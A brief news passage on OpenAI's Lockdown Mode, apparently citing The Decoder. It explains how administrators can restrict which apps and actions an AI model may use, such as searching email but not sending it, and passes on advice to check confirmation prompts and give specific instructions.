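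The restriction on live connections may remove the feature that someone seeking help with email wants. Company administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, stay available in Lockdown Mode, so they could let the assistant search staff email but not send any. Users who keep the default settings must rely more on their own caution. According to The Decoder, OpenAI advises them to check confirmation requests carefully and to give specific instructions instead of asking an agent to review their emails and do whatever is needed.
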